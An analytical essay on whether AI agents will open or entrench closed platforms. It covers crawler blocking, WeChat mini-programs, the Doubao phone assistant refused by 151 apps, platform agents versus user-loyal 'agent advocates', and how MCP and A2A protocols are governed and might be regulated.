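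The best evidence of a shift toward closed ecosystems is the growing number of restrictions on automated access. In July 2025, Cloudflare moved to block AI crawlers by default unless they had explicit permission. This default matters because many site owners never change their settings. *Towards an Agent-First Web* describes the change as part of a reactive and fragmented response. Pattison and colleagues add that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* have restricted automated access in their terms. Cloudflare also offers every site Turnstile, a free check meant to let people through and stop bots.

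Most of these measures still let people read the page in an ordinary browser. They remove the reader's choice of software, which is only part of what makes a page open. They would affect a new search engine more, because its crawler would need permission from site after site, while Google's already has access to nearly all of them. But a rule against bots doesn't show that a page has moved behind a login, and Zhong and colleagues don't count the pages that have.

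Le Hegaret, by contrast, argues that websites last because browsers already solve login, discovery and trust. This is a good reason for a shop to keep its website even if agents place most of the orders. It is a weaker reason to expect pages to stay free to read, since a newspaper with a paywall is also a website, and browsers handle logins well. The W3C also has a stake in the question, since Le Hegaret wants AI companies and the rest of the web to settle these matters there.

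Agents may also make paywalls less of a barrier. Pattison and colleagues note that an agent working in its user's logged-in browser can already reach articles the user subscribes to. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) describes a more ambitious scheme, in which an agent could read an article, decide whether it is worth the price to its user, and provably forget it if not. This addresses the problem that a reader can't judge an article before paying for it, and a publisher can't take it back once someone has read it. The publisher would lose nothing by letting the agent read the article, but it would have to trust the proof that the agent had forgotten it. The scheme also does nothing for readers who would have viewed adverts instead of paying.

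If agents ignore restrictions, site owners may respond with measures that also hurt human visitors. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, mention Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. They expect that sites could go on to poison their data or use CAPTCHAs that fewer people can solve.

### What mini-apps show

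Zhong and colleagues also observe that people in some regions already reach much online content through closed platforms. They cite research on mini-apps, small apps that run inside another app without installation. *Mini-App Ecosystems* (Schreieck, Ou and Krcmar, 2022) treats WeChat as the most successful example. WeChat launched its mini-programs in January 2017 and had 3.2 million by 2020.

WeChat users can order dinner without leaving the app. They search for Meituan, a food delivery company, open its mini-app, pick a dish and pay with WeChat Pay. Alipay, Baidu and TikTok host mini-apps too, and a mini-app made for one host doesn't work in another. According to web.dev's *Mini apps and super apps*, Baidu wants its search engine to connect people with information and also provide travel, shopping and payment through mini-apps.

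Businesses joined WeChat because it was easy and gave them access to customers. Developers told researchers that building a mini-program was much like building a website, and that it could take days, while a full app took months. They write mini-programs in JavaScript and a markup language derived from HTML, so the result is technically close to a web page, but only WeChat can open it. Tencent takes a commission on some sales and a share of advertising revenue in return for access to its users.

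So a large population can get used to reaching services through one company's app, even if no one takes down a web page. But the precedent is weaker evidence for the argument about agents. Mini-programs became popular years before language-model agents, so agents can't have caused the shift. Schreieck and colleagues also find that mini-apps reinforce ordinary mobile apps more than they replace them.

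WeChat also differs from the web that *AgentWebBench* simulates, where each site controls its own agent. WeChat decides which mini-programs to publish and how people find them. This makes it a better precedent for a web that people reach through a few assistants than for one where sites control their own agents.

The weak point of WeChat's system was finding a mini-program. There was no central store with ratings and rankings, so people relied on QR codes, links from friends and searches for names they already knew. An assistant could remove that difficulty. If a user asks for a coffee without naming a shop, the assistant finds a mini-program, and the assistant's maker gains some influence over which shop gets the order.

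### Agents as adapters

Marro and Torr of the University of Oxford argue that agents will open closed services whether or not their owners agree. They call the result universal interoperability, in which any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through an agent.

The first is translation. Suppose Jane wants to move her saved restaurants from one booking service to another. One service stores the number of diners as "party_size" and the other as "covers". A developer used to have to write and maintain a converter for each pair of services, and most didn't seem worth the effort. A language model can work out that the two fields mean the same thing and write the converter itself. Other users can then reuse that code without the model.

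The second ability is using pages made for people. If the service offers no way to export the list, an agent can open Jane's account and read the list off the screen. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any computer interaction a person can. They cite WebArena, a test of web tasks, on which the reported score rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 per cent for people.

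WebArena tests agents on copies of websites, where no owner is trying to block them. On the live sites in *ClawBench*, owners' defences stopped many runs. The argument depends on agents being able to access sites as well as navigate them.

Much depends on this because of network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people join. Marro and Torr rely on the economics of compatibility here. In a simple version, a user compares messaging services $A$ and $B$:

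$$U_A-U_B=(q_A-q_B)+v(1-\theta)(n_A-n_B)$$

Here $U$ is what a service is worth to the user, $q$ is its quality, $n$ is its number of members, and $v$ is the value of each person the user can reach. The term $\theta$ is the share of the other service's members the user can reach through an agent.

As an invented example, suppose $A$ has 90 members and $B$ has 10, each contact is worth one point, and $B$ is the better product by 20 points.

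| Share of the other service's members reachable, $\theta$ | Advantage of $A$ from its size | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 points | $A$, by 60 |
| 0.7 | 24 points | $A$, by 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 points | $B$, by 4 |

Agents can therefore break a monopoly without reaching everyone, which supports Marro and Torr's argument. But in this example, $A$ keeps its users as long as it blocks more than a quarter of the connections. Interoperability would have to be fairly reliable to change which service people choose, and a platform that is difficult but not impossible to connect to may keep its lead.

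### What happened to the Doubao phone

A large test of an agent that operates other companies' apps has already taken place in China. In December 2025, ByteDance introduced a prototype phone with an assistant based on its AI product Doubao. The assistant could read the screen and simulate taps because the phone's maker had given it a powerful system permission. It resembled the adapter that Marro and Torr describe, but it worked on apps instead of web pages.

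Many apps refused ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant. 数智前线's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reports that WeChat was one of them. ByteDance's team later proposed the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers allow or forbid automation for a whole app, a specific page or a specific action. After 30 days of public consultation, the team published a list of 151 apps that had declined, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*.

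| Group | Apps that declined |
|---|---|
| Tencent, including WeChat | 65 |
| Alibaba, including the shopping site Taobao | 23 |
| Kuaishou, a short-video company | 14 |
| Meituan | 11 |
| Others, including banks and telecom operators | 38 |

ByteDance promised that its assistant would not operate any of these apps, so interoperability was avoidable regardless of what the assistant could do. A large company may be easier to discourage than an individual running open-source software, because it has partners and a reputation to protect.

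Four groups accounted for three quarters of the refusals. Some of them have their own assistants, and the list also includes rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The list doesn't include reasons, and a bank would have reason to keep a program from operating its app even without a commercial motive. But an industry source told 数智前线 that some large app companies cited security partly because they feared Doubao would control their traffic. KFC, the retailer JD.com and Baidu had not barred the assistant by June, according to the article.

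The protocol's default is more favourable to openness. ByteDance plans to extend automation gradually to third-party apps unless their developers explicitly refuse, so a developer who does nothing has in effect allowed it. Cloudflare's default for AI crawlers is the reverse. On the two phones the list covers, most apps may therefore remain available to the agent, although the best-known ones do not.

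### Assistants that belong to platforms

Kapoor and colleagues focus on the assistant rather than the sites. They distinguish platform agents, which platform companies control and run in their own interest, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. A platform agent is like a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two parties, while an agent advocate is like a lawyer, who represents one of them.

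They expect platform agents to win by default. The large platforms already have the users and the data on how people carry out tasks, and they can buy smaller competitors. They also have billions of dollars of investment to recover. AI companies that start outside this group have reason to become platforms too, so platforms might still dominate even if the leading companies change.

An assistant also becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user. Suppose Jane's assistant has learned over three years which foods she avoids and how she likes to travel. A competitor with better software would still serve her worse at first. Marro and Torr concede that agents may only shift lock-in from the services to the models and agent software. The agent that broke the network effect in the messaging example could itself become hard for Jane to leave.

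The owner of such an assistant could then favour its own products, or those of sellers that pay it, a practice called self-preferencing. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can sometimes get around today's platforms, for instance by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. Someone who leaves the whole search to a platform's agent has fewer chances to notice a direct deal.

WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, shows how a platform agent can work. If a user asks for an iced Americano, Xiaowei chooses a chain such as Luckin or Starbucks based on the user's preferences, opens its mini-program and selects the drink. The user then confirms the order and pays manually. Xiaowei can connect to a mini-program only if both the user and the developer consent. Tencent began with 13 partner companies, including Meituan, JD.com and KFC.

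Xiaowei has about 30 million daily users, according to figures from Tencent's head of public relations reported in 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). That is large for a product still in limited testing but small compared with WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly accounts, so most people in WeChat still find services some other way.

Tencent's quarterly results announcement (腾讯控股, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布*, 2026) describes closer integration of Xiaowei with mini-programs and WeChat's own shop system to promote transactions. This gives Tencent an interest in where Xiaowei sends customers, but it isn't evidence that Xiaowei favours those shops over better offers elsewhere. ByteDance has similarly connected the Doubao app to the shops and payment system of Douyin, its video platform, so that people can buy without leaving the conversation.

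A commentary in the Chinese business press, 钛媒体's *微信AI要把豆包干不了的那件事干了* (2026), warns that Tencent could learn enough from developers who join Xiaowei to copy their services. Developers can join in an automatic mode that requires no programming, but this mode shows Tencent how their service works, including its pages, prices and procedures. Before, Tencent mainly saw what customers did on WeChat. The commentary compares the risk to Amazon's use of data about its sellers to develop its own brands. It gives no evidence that Tencent has copied anyone, but a small developer would find it hard to know.

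There is a reasonable case for assistants that work only with partners. According to the same commentary, a Doubao user booked a restaurant in May and then found that the booking didn't exist. A restaurant that has agreed to take orders from an assistant can send it a real confirmation, and both sides know whom to call when something goes wrong. Jane may well prefer a short list of restaurants that reliably honor her bookings to a long list that might not. Restaurants outside the list lose out, and so does Jane if one of them would have suited her better.

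It is still uncertain how few assistants there will be. Four products produced about 92 per cent of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured in June 2026, but the shares had shifted by August. These figures count visits by agents, not the people who depend on each agent. Google's position in search has been far more stable. A market with few leaders may still allow new ones, at least until users have built up years of history with one assistant.

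### Could users have their own agents?

Kapoor and colleagues want agent advocates to run on the user's own device or in a private, encrypted part of a data centre, so that no platform can see or redirect what they do. An advocate could combine posts from several social networks in one feed, or hold a group chat between people who use different messaging apps. It could also block attempts to track its user.

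Most people won't build such an agent, but small companies might if they can get capable models that no platform controls. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for public AI models and affordable computing power. They think depending on a large company's model is too risky, because the company could change its strategy or forbid uses that reduce its revenue.

Advocates would also need services that platforms now provide. One is a credential, which would show what an agent can do and who answers for its actions. Another is a clearing house, an independent service that would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. Kapoor and colleagues think clearing houses would not become new platforms, because a platform bundles many functions while a clearing house has only one. That is a little optimistic, since Google also began with one function.

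Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the main objections. People may prefer the platform's agent because it is convenient. A company that sells loyal agents also has investors, and may one day find it profitable to be less loyal. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. They reply that agents differ from those attempts because an agent can escape network effects for its user, so a company doesn't have to persuade everybody to move at once.

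That reply assumes that the agent can access the platforms. An agent that can't read Jane's messages or see which restaurant tables are available can't weaken the platforms that hold that information, and the Doubao case suggests that the most important platforms will be the first to refuse access. Kapoor and colleagues anticipate this and call on competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents. Their position is closer to that of Pattison and colleagues than to the idea that technology alone will open the web. Kolt and Lazar worked on both papers, so the agreement isn't independent.

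### Why open protocols are not enough

A shop can use an open protocol and still refuse a particular agent. Suppose the owner of Omar's parts shop launches a shopping assistant and would like customers to use it. The shop already runs an MCP server, and Omar's assistant comes from a competitor. The server could treat that assistant worse at several points:

1. It could refuse to connect to software that the shop hasn't approved.
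2. It could accept the connection but not issue the token that an order requires.
3. It could issue the token but leave out the function that sorts pumps by price.
4. It could offer every function but allow only ten requests an hour, or charge for each one.

All of these messages could follow the protocol. MCP specifies how to ask and how to answer, but the shop decides what to answer. The maker of Omar's assistant could likewise decline to connect to a shop that doesn't pay commission.

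A developer told 数智前线 that WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, relies on mini-programs adapted to MCP-style interfaces, and that each company decides which functions to expose. Agent developers may be familiar with the format, but Tencent controls the assistant that uses it.

Tencent does let some outside assistants use WeChat. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) describes a feature that lets the voice assistants on certain phones send WeChat messages and start calls. WeChat worked on it with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. The feature widened access to an app that had long restricted outside assistants, but it covered only a few functions and chosen partners, and ByteDance's assistant remained blocked.

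Marro and Torr note that the internet's basic protocols are open to everyone, yet most of the services people use on top of them are walled gardens. HTTP did not prevent this, and there is little reason to think MCP will.

Open protocols still help, though more modestly. A small company can build one connection for all the shops that will admit it, instead of a separate one for each. A user who changes assistants can keep using the same services. An open protocol also makes it harder for a company to break its rivals' products by changing the format, unless that company controls the protocol.

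### Who governs the protocols

Marro and Torr worry about that last condition because MCP came from Anthropic and A2A from Google. Both protocols have since moved towards shared control. Google announced that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, would take charge of A2A. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation with its own governing board and technical committee.

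| Body | Work on agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP | In use |
| W3C | WebMCP, and a note on the duties of user agents | A draft outside the standards track, and a note without formal endorsement |
| IETF | Signed requests from agents, and a vocabulary for preferences about AI | Drafts |

Large companies still have influence under shared control. Microsoft helped to write WebMCP, and employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the draft on signed requests. These companies have the engineers and the most experience with the problem, so their involvement is probably necessary. Their involvement also means that a small publisher or a maker of agent advocates has to find time to attend the working groups if it wants its needs considered. Marro and Torr urge academics and open-source developers to join the groups for this reason. They also want agent software to include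 adapters between MCP, A2A and later protocols.

None of this lets a standards body decide whom Amazon or Tencent must admit. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examines a wider set of agent protocols and payment systems and finds plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

Rules on admitting agents would have to come from legislators, regulators or contracts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use, and perhaps require an API for authorised agents. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Europe's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones. Marro and Torr support such laws but expect them to arrive slowly, after the leading companies have secured their positions.

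A duty to admit every agent could also make the web less open. A recipe site that had to serve agents for free might put its recipes behind a login, where people couldn't read them either. A narrower rule would apply only to large platforms and only to discrimination. If a platform offered a function to its own assistant or a partner's, it would have to offer it to any other agent that met the same security conditions. Tencent would then have to let Doubao send the messages that Honor's assistant can send, unless it could show that Doubao was less safe. The recipe site could still refuse agents and leave its pages open to people.
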